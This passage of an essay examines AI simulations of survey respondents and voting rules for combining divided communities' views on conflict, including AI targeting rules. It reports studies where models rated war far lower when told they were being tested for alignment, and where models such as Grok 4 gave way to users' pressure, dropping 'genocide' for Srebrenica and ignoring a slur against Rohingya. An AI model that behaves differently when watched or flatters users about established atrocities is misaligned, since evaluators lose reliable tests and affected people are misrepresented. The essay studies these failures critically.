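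Simulations of particular people can also be accurate when researchers know a lot about them. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes agents built from people's interviews or survey answers. The agents matched those people's answers 82 to 86 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80 percent of their answers after two weeks, an agent that gets 68 percent right scores 85 percent. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) lists this among the promising early results for such "digital twins". In a war zone, though, interviewing residents is the dangerous step, and researchers who have already done it have less need for simulations.

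Newer systems need no interviews. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one that runs on a laptop and correctly predicts the direction of 84.3 percent of differences between groups. A system that never predicted a difference would score 50 percent. The test questions came from families of surveys included in the system's training data, which makes the task easier. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compares simulated answers with a random-sample survey in Chile. Accuracy was above 90 percent on questions about trust, but varied considerably from question to question.

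### What simulations leave out

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, varied the profiles used to simulate respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries and compared the simulated answers to 42 questions with the real ones. When the profile contained only sex, age and year of birth, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was about zero. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Adding income, education, politics and other details brought no consistent improvement.

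Within a country, the simulations were almost useless for telling one person from another. The typical correlation between a simulated person's answer and the real person's was no higher than 0.03, while a simple statistical formula using five demographic facts reached 0.21. Wang also estimated national averages more accurately than the model by averaging the results of a country's neighbours, with a typical error of 5.6 percent of the scale, against 18 percent for the model.

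The simulated answers also varied too little, with a spread only about 60 percent of the real one. This can make a minority seem much smaller than it is. Suppose people's answers on a scale from 0 to 10 follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. About one person in 18 would answer 9 or above. If the standard deviation shrinks to 1.5, only about one in 260 would. A designer who relied on the simulation might conclude that almost nobody in the district held the strong view.

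Wang used two small models, far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and wrote every profile in English. Stronger models may do better, but there is evidence that size alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns simulated a poll on approval of Donald Trump and came within 2.1 points of the real result. On newer or less prominent questions, their simulation was off by as much as 12.8 points, and newer models did not help. They work with Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, so they had an interest in this result.

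The Pew Research Center also sells no simulations, but it has less reason to want them to fail than a survey company competing for clients. Its test of digital twins reached a similar conclusion. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) that the twins estimated American opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), the same researchers add that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between groups and made some answers look almost universal. In FATA, such errors would make Pashtuns look more different from other Pakistanis than they were, and more like one another. They could easily hide the views of the Shia of Lower Kurram, who saw the strikes as a check on the Taliban.

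Simulating more respondents doesn't solve any of these problems. A million would reduce the margin of error to 0.1 points, but if the model is wrong about the population by 12 points, the estimate will still be off by 12 points.

### Wording and language

Human answers depend on wording, but simulated ones can reverse because of a detail a person would hardly notice. Wang's model ranked countries almost backwards on whether same-sex couples should be allowed to adopt, with a correlation of −0.73. A low number meant agreement on that question, but Wang had given the model the scale as numbers without labels. When Wang labelled both ends in words, most such reversals disappeared. An analyst who has real answers can spot a mistake like this, but where no survey has been done, a backwards result would look as convincing as a correct one.

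A model's answers also depend on the language of the question. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, put 20 statements about the war in Ukraine to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages. Half the statements favoured Russia's case and half Ukraine's. The score was average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so a negative score leans towards Ukraine. It was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

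The models were giving their own answers rather than imitating anyone, but the results still bear on simulation. Scores were higher in the languages of countries where more people view Russia favourably, so the language of a prompt carries some information about opinion. But it is a poor guide to how favourable that opinion is, since the answers in Russian clearly leaned towards Ukraine, unlike Russian public opinion.

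Chupilkin suggests that propaganda may have entered the models' training text, but did not trace any. The Sango result may instead reflect how little text exists in that language. A model that handles Sango badly may give similar scores to opposite statements, which would pull the result towards zero. Either way, someone who simulated villagers in a small language would get a different answer from someone who used English, and would have no way to tell which was closer to the villagers' views.

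Checking a simulation requires real answers from the population it imitates. Researchers have mostly done this with data from peaceful countries with good surveys. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) introduces a test of eleven public datasets, mostly from North America and Europe. Good results on such data are weak evidence that a model can simulate people who have fled repeatedly and fear both armies.

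The problem is worse for North Waziristan. A model's picture of the district comes from text about it, which probably includes the 2010 poll, Shah's articles and the replies of Shah's critics. If a simulation put support for the strikes at 50 percent, the figure might only be an average of the conflicting claims in that text. It could not be new evidence about which side was right, because the simulation would include no new answers from residents.

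### How models handle questions about war

Developers may also want to know whether a model's own judgements about war reflect the values that people have tried to give it, but testing for this can change the result. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 current models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low forecasts for five factors: the chance of success, support at home, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Every model rated each scenario ten times as it stood and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

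That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models gave lower ratings. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, but when it was included, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. Civilian deaths did not clearly gain weight once Chupilkin allowed for the generally lower ratings. They had the largest effect mainly because the chance of success and support at home counted for less. Someone who saw only the ratings given with the sentence would think that most of the models put civilians first.

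The scenarios gave little detail and no army would decide on a war this way, so the ratings don't predict what a military system would recommend. They do show that if a developer tells a model the purpose of a test, the test may measure behaviour that won't occur in use. Simulated respondents' answers could also shift if the prompt mentions values or safety, so researchers should run the prompt with and without that mention and publish both results.

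Models can also fail people in a conflict more directly, by misrepresenting what happened to them. In May 2026, *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested nine configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, each in 90 short conversations about places such as Ukraine, Myanmar and the Balkans. Another model scored the conversations from 1 to 10 for faults such as treating proven atrocities as matters of opinion or failing to recognize ethnic slurs, and a score of 7 or more counted as a failure. The best configuration failed in 6 percent of conversations and the worst, xAI's Grok 4, in 47 percent.

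Most of the models did much worse when the user pressed for "balance" about crimes that courts or strong evidence had already established, and five of the nine failed at least 80 percent of the time. In one conversation, the user wanted a summary of the 1995 massacre of Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica, which international courts have ruled a genocide, and mentioned that Serbian partners disliked that word. Grok 4 removed "genocide" from the title and presented the ruling as one interpretation among several. In another, a user who was preparing an aid assessment in Myanmar called the Rohingya "kalar", a slur. Grok 4 did not flag the slur and described Rohingya identity as "a point of contention". If aid workers used such an answer to decide whom to register, people could lose food or medicine.

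The small samples are one reason for some caution about the exact percentages. Each kind of pressure accounts for only about 15 of a model's 90 conversations, so a failure rate of 87 percent means 13 out of 15. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models tested. Two peacebuilding practitioners scored some of the conversations to calibrate it, but the good agreement between its repeated runs shows only that it was consistent. All nine configurations are also older than the best models of late 2026. These limitations don't affect the Srebrenica exchange, which anyone can read and judge.

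Models did not always give better answers about conflicts that have more written about them. Conversations about Israel and Palestine and about Ukraine had the worst average scores, while those about Rwanda were among the best. Perhaps models learn more competing accounts of a famous, ongoing war. Answers may also be harder to score where courts have settled less, because a balanced answer is sometimes the right one.

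Kryshtal does not establish why pressure works so well, but suggests that training models to be helpful may reward them for going along with the user. If so, raters who live far from any war may be part of the cause, because an even-handed answer looks fair to someone with no stake in the conflict. Adding survivors to the pool of raters might help, but a vote among raters should not decide questions of fact, such as whether a court has ruled that a massacre was genocide.

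### Why a prediction is not permission

If all these problems were solved and a model could predict exactly how residents would answer, an army would have valuable knowledge of what they thought. It would still not have their consent, which only the residents can give.

Doctors sometimes act on a prediction of what a patient would want, as when they ask the relatives of an unconscious patient who needs an operation. Those relatives know the patient well, and the operation is for the patient's own good. Residents of a war zone, unlike an unconscious patient, can speak for themselves, though doing so is often unsafe, and strikes near their homes serve other people's purposes as well as their own. If a simulation predicts that 79 of 100 villagers would accept the risk, it also predicts that 21 would not, and Wang's results suggest that it could not identify which ones.

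Real respondents can also do things that a simulation doesn't allow, such as rejecting the choice on offer, asking who will see their answers, demanding compensation in return, or changing their minds after the first strike. The Pew Research Center accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but maintains that asking real people is central to the purpose of polling. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* similarly argues that a decision's legitimacy often depends on giving a voice to the people it affects most. An official who controls the prompt can also keep rewording it until the simulated public agrees, and there are no real respondents to object that their answers were misreported.

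Simulation is more useful before a survey than in place of one. Pollsters could run a draft questionnaire through several models to find ambiguous scales and missing options, then try the revision on a few people who have reached safety. They could also record each model's predictions before fieldwork begins. If a model's predictions turned out badly wrong for the people surveyed, nobody should use it to estimate the values of people the pollsters couldn't reach.

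## How can a divided community's answers be combined?

Real respondents disagree, and somebody has to turn their answers into a rule that an army or an aid agency can follow. Few people have tried this across the front lines of a war. In one attempt, between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used an online platform and a language model to look for demands they could all support. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) ran the project with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of civil society organisations in the region. Their paper, *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describes it as a practical effort and not an experiment, so there was no comparison group to show which parts of the method mattered.

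### Three groups and four rounds

The organisers sorted participants into Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either of the other groups. Each group first held its own round. The first group had to start without any sign of goodwill from the others, and the organisers chose Israeli Jews to go first because of the imbalance of power. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza went second and Palestinian citizens of Israel third. About 100 people took part in these rounds, and about 120 in the joint round that followed.

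In the separate rounds, people described their values, their hopes and their red lines, meaning acts that could make further talks impossible. They named some lines they would not cross themselves and others they would not let the other side cross. Some of these matched. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. The organisers told every group about such matches before the joint round.

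One Israeli red line ruled out justifying the attack of 7 October. Some of the Israelis and Palestinians reviewing the results worried that it would also stop anyone from discussing why the attack had happened. They settled on allowing explanations of the attack's causes but not claims that it was morally right.

Every round had the same four steps.

1. Participants joined a collective dialogue, an online exchange in which they wrote anonymous answers to a prompt and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could vote on every answer, so the software, a commercial platform called Remesh, predicted the missing votes from those people had cast.
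2. The organisers picked out the answers that seemed likely to win support across the divides.
3. A GPT-4 model from OpenAI merged answers that repeated an idea and drafted a clear statement of each idea, keeping the participants' own phrases. Language experts and representatives of the different sides then reviewed the drafts.
4. Participants voted on the final statements, saying how far they agreed with each one and ranking them. This vote involved no predictions and no AI.

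In the final vote, participants could reject statements that the model or the reviewers had distorted, but they could not restore ideas lost in the second or third step.

People took part in Hebrew or Palestinian Arabic in the separate rounds, and could also use English in the last one. Google Translate translated the live messages, and nobody checked the translations before people voted on them. The organisers tested the model's drafts more carefully. They had it write statements from instructions in English and in each local language, then asked native speakers to choose between the results without knowing which was which. The speakers always preferred the statements that came from instructions and examples in their own language. There is another reason to check a model's work in each language. Wählisch and Kufus (2025), in *Leveraging AI in peace processes*, cite a study in which GPT-3.5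 gave casualty figures for Israeli air strikes that were 34 percent lower on average in Hebrew than in Arabic.

The joint round produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90 percent agreement in every group, and five messages to residents of the region, each with at least 84 percent. The organisers combined the demands into a joint letter, which ALLMEP could use in its work with governments.

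The participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, so their views do not represent those of Israelis and Palestinians in general. Many people in both societies would refuse to join such a conversation. To address this, Konya and colleagues suggest having a varied group of volunteers write the statements online, then having interviewers put the final vote to proper samples by telephone and in person, including in refugee camps. This seems feasible, since the Palestinian institute PSR has already interviewed people in Gaza's shelters.

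### The United Nations' dialogues

The United Nations has used Remesh in peace efforts since 2020 and has run more than 60 dialogues on it, according to Konya and colleagues. CMI (2026), a Finnish peace foundation, says the UN has used it in places including Afghanistan, Guatemala, Libya and Yemen, and that up to 1,000 people can take part at once.

In June 2020, over 500 Yemenis spent three hours answering questions about a ceasefire, the peace process and humanitarian aid. *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*, an account by the UN envoy's office (OSESGY), includes interviews with two of them. Ahmed Baider, a journalist in Sana'a, thought anonymity was the most important feature because it let people talk freely, but slow internet forced him to keep reloading the page. Muna Luqman, who founded an aid organisation, left most of the open questions unanswered because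 they changed too quickly. The open questions were where people could raise their own concerns, so the dialogue probably lost the most input from those with the worst connections.

A later consultation in Yemen avoided the rush. *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (Kufus, 2026), a report for the Toda Peace Institute, describes how CMI questioned 150 young people in 17 governorates through a WhatsApp chatbot, which let them reply by voice or text whenever it suited them.

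The UN mission in Libya (UNSMIL) held its first digital dialogue in October 2020 with about 1,000 people aged 18 to 30. Another 1,000 Libyans took part in a dialogue in January 2021, and 76 percent of them favoured national elections on 24 December that year, according to UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021). The acting UN envoy quoted that figure to the Security Council twelve days after the January dialogue, according to UNSMIL.

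A national percentage can hide large differences between regions. If a share *a* of all participants agree, and a share *q* of all participants come from one region, agreement in that region could be as low as (*a* − (1 − *q*))/*q*, or zero if that is negative. If eastern Libya supplied a quarter of the participants, the national figure of 76 percent would be compatible with only 4 percent support in the east. There is no reason to think opinion was that lopsided, but the Security Council could not have ruled that out from the figure it heard. The elections did not take place on the planned date.

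UNSMIL has since combined a small forum with a large survey. Its *Structured Dialogue drew on ideas from thousands of Libyans* describes a body of about 120 members that presented recommendations in June 2026, after nearly 6,000 people answered an online survey on the same issues.

### The same answers under different rules

Suppose an army must choose between two rules for an AI system that recommends air strikes. Under the fast rule, the army fires as soon as the system identifies a commander. Under the waiting rule, it fires only after an observer has checked who else is in the house. Residents belong to three groups and may agree with both rules, one or neither.

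| Group | Share of residents (%) | Agree with the fast rule (%) | Agree with the waiting rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 55 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 62 |

Write *a*(*s*, *G*) for the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*, and *w*(*G*) for the group's share of the population. Pooling counts everyone equally:

pooled agreement = sum over all groups of *w*(*G*) × *a*(*s*, *G*)

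For the fast rule, this is 0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.6 × 90 = 74 percent. For the waiting rule, it is 61 percent. Both have a majority, but the fast rule's is larger.

Max-min agreement is the agreement a statement gets in the group that likes it least:

max-min agreement = the smallest *a*(*s*, *G*) of any group

The waiting rule wins with a score of 55, against 20 for the fast rule. Konya and colleagues call this scoring method an equal-power metric, because a group has the same influence however many of its members take part. That suited a dialogue whose organisers did not want to turn people away to keep the groups the same size.

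Agreement doesn't show which statement people care about most, so the peacebuilders also ranked the statements. A Dowdall score gives a statement one point from each person who ranks it first, half a point from each who ranks it second, a third of a point for third place, and so on. The organisers worked out the score within each group and then averaged the groups:

Dowdall(*s*, *G*) = sum over all places *k* of (1/*k*) × the share of *G* that ranks *s* in place *k*

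equal-power Dowdall(*s*) = the average of Dowdall(*s*, *G*) over all groups

Suppose everyone in one group ranks a statement first, everyone in another ranks it second, and a third group splits evenly between first and third place. The groups' scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.67, which average 0.72. If the first group supplied 80 percent of the participants and the others 10 percent each, averaging across all participants would give 0.92.

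All of these equal-power scores require somebody to name the groups beforehand. The method behind Community Notes, which the social network X uses to decide which corrections to show under posts, finds the division in the votes themselves. It predicts person *p*'s vote on statement *s*, with 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, as

predicted vote = *μ* + *i*(*p*) + *i*(*s*) + *f*(*p*) × *f*(*s*)

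Here *μ* is the general tendency to agree, *i*(*p*) is how readily this person agrees with anything, and *i*(*s*) is the statement's appeal to people on every side. The two *f* terms place the person and the statement on a line between the opposing camps. A computer calculates the values that best fit the votes.

If two people are at opposite ends of the line, at 1 and −1, and *μ* and *i*(*p*) are zero, a partisan statement with *i*(*s*) = 0.1 and *f*(*s*) = 0.8 gets predicted votes of 0.9 and −0.7. A statement with *i*(*s*) = 0.5 and *f*(*s*) = 0.1 gets 0.6 and 0.4. The second statement's highest predicted vote is lower, but its appeal score, *i*(*s*), is five times as high. Konya and colleagues used this model alongside max-min agreement to find candidate statements, but left the model out of the final count.

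Their final results for the demands to world leaders show how much the choice of score can matter even when everyone agrees. The last column comes from an instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the statement with the fewest first-place rankings and recounts. The organisers averaged the first-place shares across the three groups before each removal.

| Demand | Max-min agreement (%) | Equal-power Dowdall score | Runoff rank |
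|---|---|---|---|
| An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Recognition of both sides' trauma | 90 | 0.27 | 2 |
| An international fund for a lasting solution | 93 | 0.33 | 3 |
| A place for civil society in peace talks | 94 | 0.29 | 4 |
| A coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93 | 0.31 | 5 |

The ceasefire was clearly the priority, since a Dowdall score of 0.88 means that roughly three quarters or more of the average group put it first. The order of the other four demands depends on which measure is used. Recognising trauma came second in the runoff but last on the other two measures, probably because a few people felt strongly about it and many others put it near the bottom. The demand for civil society to join the talks had the highest max-min agreement, as one would expect from a group of civil society organisations. The ranking would matter a great deal to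 an agency that could fund only one demand, but it mattered little for a letter that could include all five.

### Who defines the groups?

In the army example, suppose group A consists of two equal halves. In the hills, 95 percent of people agree with the waiting rule and 20 percent agree with the fast rule. People in the town mostly reject both, perhaps because they want no strikes at all, with 15 percent agreeing with the waiting rule and 20 percent with the fast rule. Nobody has changed their mind, and group A's overall figures are still 55 and 20 percent. But if the organisers count the halves as separate groups, the waiting rule's max-min score falls from 55 to 15, the fast rule's stays at 20, and the fast rule wins.

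In a community of 2,000, each half of A has 100 people. Twenty townspeople accept the fast rule and 15 accept the waiting rule, so a difference of five people in a town that dislikes both rules decides the result for everyone. Splitting a group can lower a statement's max-min score but never raise it, because a group's agreement is the average of its parts and at least one part must be at or below that average. Whoever draws the boundaries can therefore give a statement a low score by separating out a small enough group that dislikes it.

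Averaging the groups is less fragile. The waiting rule leads the fast rule both before the split (59 to 57) and after it (58 to 48). But the split also raises A's members' share of influence from a third to a half, because they now make up two of the four groups. This gives a faction an incentive to claim that it is two groups.

The peacebuilders' dialogue involved the same kind of choice. The organisers used three groups, so an equal-power average gives the two Palestinian groups two thirds of the influence. If they had used two, Israelis and Palestinians, each would have had half, and Palestinian citizens of Israel would have had to join one or the other. The organisers had a good reason for their choice, but someone who disliked the results could object to it, and the disagreement couldn't be resolved mathematically. They could have reported the results under both groupings. If the same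 statements had ranked highest in each, the disagreement would hardly have mattered.

Letting the votes define the groups, as Community Notes does, takes this power away from the organisers, but X's software places all disagreement on a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the underlying model to 212.9 million ratings and found that people disagreed along at least two lines. They interpreted the stronger one as left against right and the other as trust or distrust of institutions. Notes on Israel and Gaza were spread about as widely along the second line as along the first. A one-line model can group people together because they vote alike on most things, even if they disagree on the question at hand. In a war, the strongest division is likely to be between the warring sides, so a one-line model could miss disagreements between secular and religious people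 or between supporters and opponents of a militia.

The method also needs plenty of voters on each side. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published a smaller share of the Greek notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the gap in publication disappeared. Such a system can therefore leave out a small community's answers simply because too few of its members vote.

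The people who will have to live with the result are best placed to define the groups, and they should do so before anyone sees the votes. Representatives of the sides can argue over a list of groups, as the peacebuilders' reviewers argued over the wording of prompts. If they can't agree on the list, that is useful to know before anyone announces common ground.

### Should people in danger count for more?

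In social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, a rule is called anonymous if it treats all voters alike, so that the result stays the same when any two people swap ballots. Equal-power metrics deliberately violate anonymity by giving each group equal weight, whatever its size. If three groups had 60, 40 and 20 members, each person in the smallest group would have three times as much influence on the average of the groups as each person in the largest.

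*The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) mentions two reasons to depart from equal treatment: some people know more than others, and people differ in bargaining power or legal rights. Residents of a bombed district can appeal to both, because they know what happens there and others make the decision. They also have the more direct claim that the missiles fall on them.

An organiser can build this into the pooled count by weighting each person by the danger they face. Suppose the strikes in the example fall mainly on A. The waiting rule overtakes the fast rule once each member of A counts for more than 4.8 other people. If A's members faced ten times the danger and counted ten times as much, the waiting rule would win by 58 percent to 48. Redrawing A's borders would not change the result, because the weight belongs to each person, not the group.

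The weights are still open to dispute. The army is likely to have the best data on where it strikes, but it also has an interest in the result. People also face more than one danger. In Pakistan's tribal areas, the Shia of Lower Kurram feared the Taliban more than the drones, so weights based only on missiles would have reduced their say in a campaign they thought protected them. Exposure should include the danger people face when the army holds back as well as the danger from its strikes, though the danger from strikes is much easier to map.

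Giving more weight to the answers of people who face more danger seems right for choices about how to spread that danger, such as how close to a house a missile may land. When a choice affects everyone about equally, such as which languages an aid agency's chatbot should support first, there is less reason to weight some answers more than others, as long as small language groups still get a service they can use.

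### May a small group say no?

Max-min agreement nearly gives every group a veto. If the army adopted only rules that at least half of every group accepted, 51 people in A's town could block a rule that the other 1,949 residents wanted.

Whether that is reasonable depends on what happens when nobody can agree. If blocking a rule means that the army doesn't fire into the town, the 51 have a strong case, because they are refusing a danger to themselves and their neighbours. But if blocking a plan means that no food arrives anywhere, they are harming others. A veto also favours people who are content with things as they are. One of the peacebuilders' messages to residents was "We must all demand the end of occupation and settlement expansion". In the group that liked it least, 84 percent supported it. If the organisers had required 90 percent for everything, that message would have failed, while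 all five demands to world leaders would still have passed.

Konya and colleagues did not publish results for separate groups because they feared someone might use them to sow division. That is understandable during a war, but it means outsiders can't tell which group was least willing to demand an end to the occupation.

A narrower veto would avoid the worst of these problems. A group could block a rule that put its own members in more danger than before, but not one that harmed only other people. No vote, weighted or not, could approve an attack that the law of war forbids.

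A ranking also needs a minimum score. In A's town, 80 percent of people rejected the fast rule and 85 percent rejected the waiting rule, yet the max-min comparison still ranked the fast rule first. An official could truthfully report that it had won under a method designed to protect minorities. If the organisers had also asked about a ban on strikes, or refused to endorse any option supported by less than half of a group, the town's opposition to both rules would have been clear.

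### Women and minorities inside a group

Protecting groups doesn't necessarily protect the people within them. The formula for the Libyan figure can be used to estimate roughly whose disagreement could be hidden. If 90 percent of a group agrees with a statement and half its members are women, at least 80 percent of the women must agree. But if a minority makes up a fifth of the group, as few as 50 percent of its members could agree. For the message about the occupation, which had 84 percent agreement, that could fall to 20 percent. Very high agreement therefore protects women well because they are numerous, but it gives small minorities little protection.

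The dialogue treated Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank as one group, although wartime surveys have found large differences of opinion between them. If Gazans had been a fifth of that group, half of them could have opposed a statement that 90 percent of the group supported. Gazans were the ones living through the war that the statements were about, so their views should have been reported separately.

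Women, Gazans, the young and the devout could be counted as groups too, but the minimum score across groups would then be unstable. In a group of 20, one person shifts the score by five percentage points, and the more small groups there are, the more likely one is to score low by chance. Konya and colleagues worried about this in the earlier steps, where many of the votes were predictions. A wrong prediction for one subgroup could have removed a statement that bridged the main divide, so they also used the Community Notes model to choose candidate statements.

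Organisers would do better to treat subgroup results as a warning. If women in a group are 30 points less favourable than men, the organisers should go back and ask why before announcing anything. They would have to avoid publishing figures for subgroups so small that readers could identify the members.

Some people also have more say than others in the discussion before a vote. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) examined groups with a hierarchy and concluded that anonymity was not enough. Anonymity let members of a minority dissent without social risk, but it could also make their contribution feel no longer theirs. Speaking openly helped them keep that sense of ownership but exposed them to social risk and to being sidelined. In a war zone safety has to come first, so anonymity is still the right default. Organisers could also give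 women a separate round before the joint one, as the peacebuilders did for each national group.

### What the theorems rule out

It is natural to hope that a cleverer rule would avoid these disputes. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that for rankings there is none. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out the conditions that Arrow wanted a rule to meet:

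- It works whatever rankings people submit.
- It produces a complete and consistent ranking for the group.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, the only rule that meets all of these conditions is a dictatorship, in which the group's ranking always follows one person's preferences. In practice, designers give up the last condition, which they can do in many ways. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options, here called X, Y and Z. Four people choose the order XYZ, four XZY, nine YZX, four ZXY and two ZYX.

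Three respectable methods produce three different winners from the same ballots. A Borda count gives two points for first place and one for second, and Z wins with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. An instant runoff removes Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 to 11. In pairwise comparisons, X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8, so each option loses to another. Ranked pairs resolves this cycle by ignoring the narrowest victory, X's over Y, and Y wins.

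Arrow's theorem doesn't directly apply to agreement votes. When people judge each statement separately, adding a new statement need not change the scores of the others, and max-min agreement uses this property. But agreement alone can't show priorities, as the demand for civil society's inclusion illustrates.

Another theorem, proved by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, is that every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people an incentive to misreport what they want. Conitzer and colleagues imagine an evaluator who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to each give it 6. By giving it 0 instead of 3, the evaluator lowers the average from 5 to 4. The median, the middle score, would be 6 either way, so the evaluator would gain nothing by lying.

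Equal-power rules give people an incentive to misreport their group, because each member of a small group has more influence. In an anonymous online dialogue, people report their own group, so a faction that wanted to wreck the peacebuilders' dialogue could have sent ten people to register in the smallest group and vote against everything. This was harder to do because ALLMEP's organisers were inviting people from a network they knew. An open dialogue would need someone to check identities, which could endanger participants. The safest arrangement is probably for trusted local organisations to hand out single-use links without recording who used which one.

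### Combining preferences inside a model

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under ideal conditions, the usual method of training a chatbot on human ratings ranks answers exactly as a voting rule called the Borda count would. Those conditions are unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Because the score pools all raters, a small minority of them has little influence.

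The method has several known faults. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that it can pass over the option that a majority ranks first. Near-copies of answers can also affect the results. If a model generates ten versions of one answer and two of another, the scores of both can change even though nobody's opinion has. In practice, developers can't give every answer its own score, so they must use one formula for all answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a formula can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

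The peacebuilders' organisers had the model merge nearly identical statements and people check the result. Merging also had political consequences. "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" contains two demands, and a vote on the pair can't show how much support each would have had alone. Bundling them may have made agreement possible, since each side could see its most urgent concern in the sentence. This is a legitimate bargain, but people should know that they are voting on one.

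When majority preferences form a cycle, developers could choose at random. A maximal lottery sets the odds so that no other option or mixture of options would beat it on average in a vote. For the 23 ballots above, it picks Y 64 percent of the time, X 27 percent and Z 9 percent. Random choice could suit a chatbot asked about a contested question, since different users would hear different views. It would be a bad way to set the rules for air strikes, because residents could never learn what behaviour was safe.

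Max-min agreement and other methods that favour broad support also need better data than developers usually collect. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that is worth 2 to everyone with one that is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but many people would think the first fairer. If each rater makes only one comparison, researchers can't tell from the data whether a population is indifferent or evenly split between strong opposing views. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough. Designers can easily apply this by asking each person more than one question and keeping that person's answers together.

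A divided community's answers don't always have to be combined. Conitzer and colleagues suggest building separate systems for groups that want different things. An aid agency's chatbot could keep no records in a district where people fear surveillance, but remember past requests in one where people find that convenient. An army can't use separate systems for neighbours on one street, because a missile aimed at one house endangers the people next door.

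### Does common ground mean platitudes?

A method that rewards broad agreement may just find statements that nobody could object to. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that abstract statements win support across divides more easily than concrete ones, and that the results may be too vague to serve as the basis of a peace agreement. Their list gives some support to this worry, since the statement that everyone must condemn violence and promote human dignity reached 93 percent in every group, and the one about the occupation reached 84. Kufus found something similar among young Yemenis, who broadly supported an existing political vision for the country but were sharply divided over reconciliation, international involvement and whether democracy or stability should come first.

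Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vague statements do better. They measured a statement's ambiguity by describing concrete cases and asking readers whether the statement permits or forbids each one. If a share *x* of readers say it permits a case, the disagreement is 4*x*(1 − *x*). This is 0 when all readers agree, 0.36 when they split nine to one, and 1 when they split evenly. The statement's score is the average disagreement over all the cases.

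They applied this to four online public consultations, one in Taiwan about ride-hailing and three in Austria about climate policy, and compared how ambiguous each statement was with how much the less favourable of two opposing camps agreed with it. More ambiguous statements did not win broader support in any of the consultations. In a British experiment where a model drafted compromise statements for small groups, fewer people agreed strongly with the more ambiguous statements and more agreed slightly or stayed neutral, but these statements won over hardly any opponents.

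This is encouraging, but it doesn't fully answer the charge. The study used language models as readers, and in the one comparison with human readers, which covered 20 university speech policies, the two groups' scores had a correlation of only 0.48. The people voting in Taiwan and Austria were also not doing so during a war. Finally, the study measured only ambiguity, so it can't rule out that a statement was clear but trivial.

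The peacebuilders' results are less bland than the charge suggests. In the summer of 2024 Israel's government was refusing to end the war, so an immediate ceasefire was a specific demand with powerful opponents. Konya and colleagues add that many people at the time doubted any meaningful agreement was possible. Agreement on dignity may have helped persuade people to stay for the harder questions.

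The designer of an AI system, though, needs statements that settle particular cases. Nearly everyone would support "Strikes must spare civilians", including armies that kill many civilians. Dong and colleagues' method for measuring ambiguity could also be used as a step in a dialogue. After people agree on the sentence, the organisers would describe a strike on a commander who is at home with two neighbours and ask whether the sentence forbids it. If half of those who agreed say yes and half say no, they have not agreed on a rule, and the organisers should put the case itself to a vote.

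### Equal votes and unequal power

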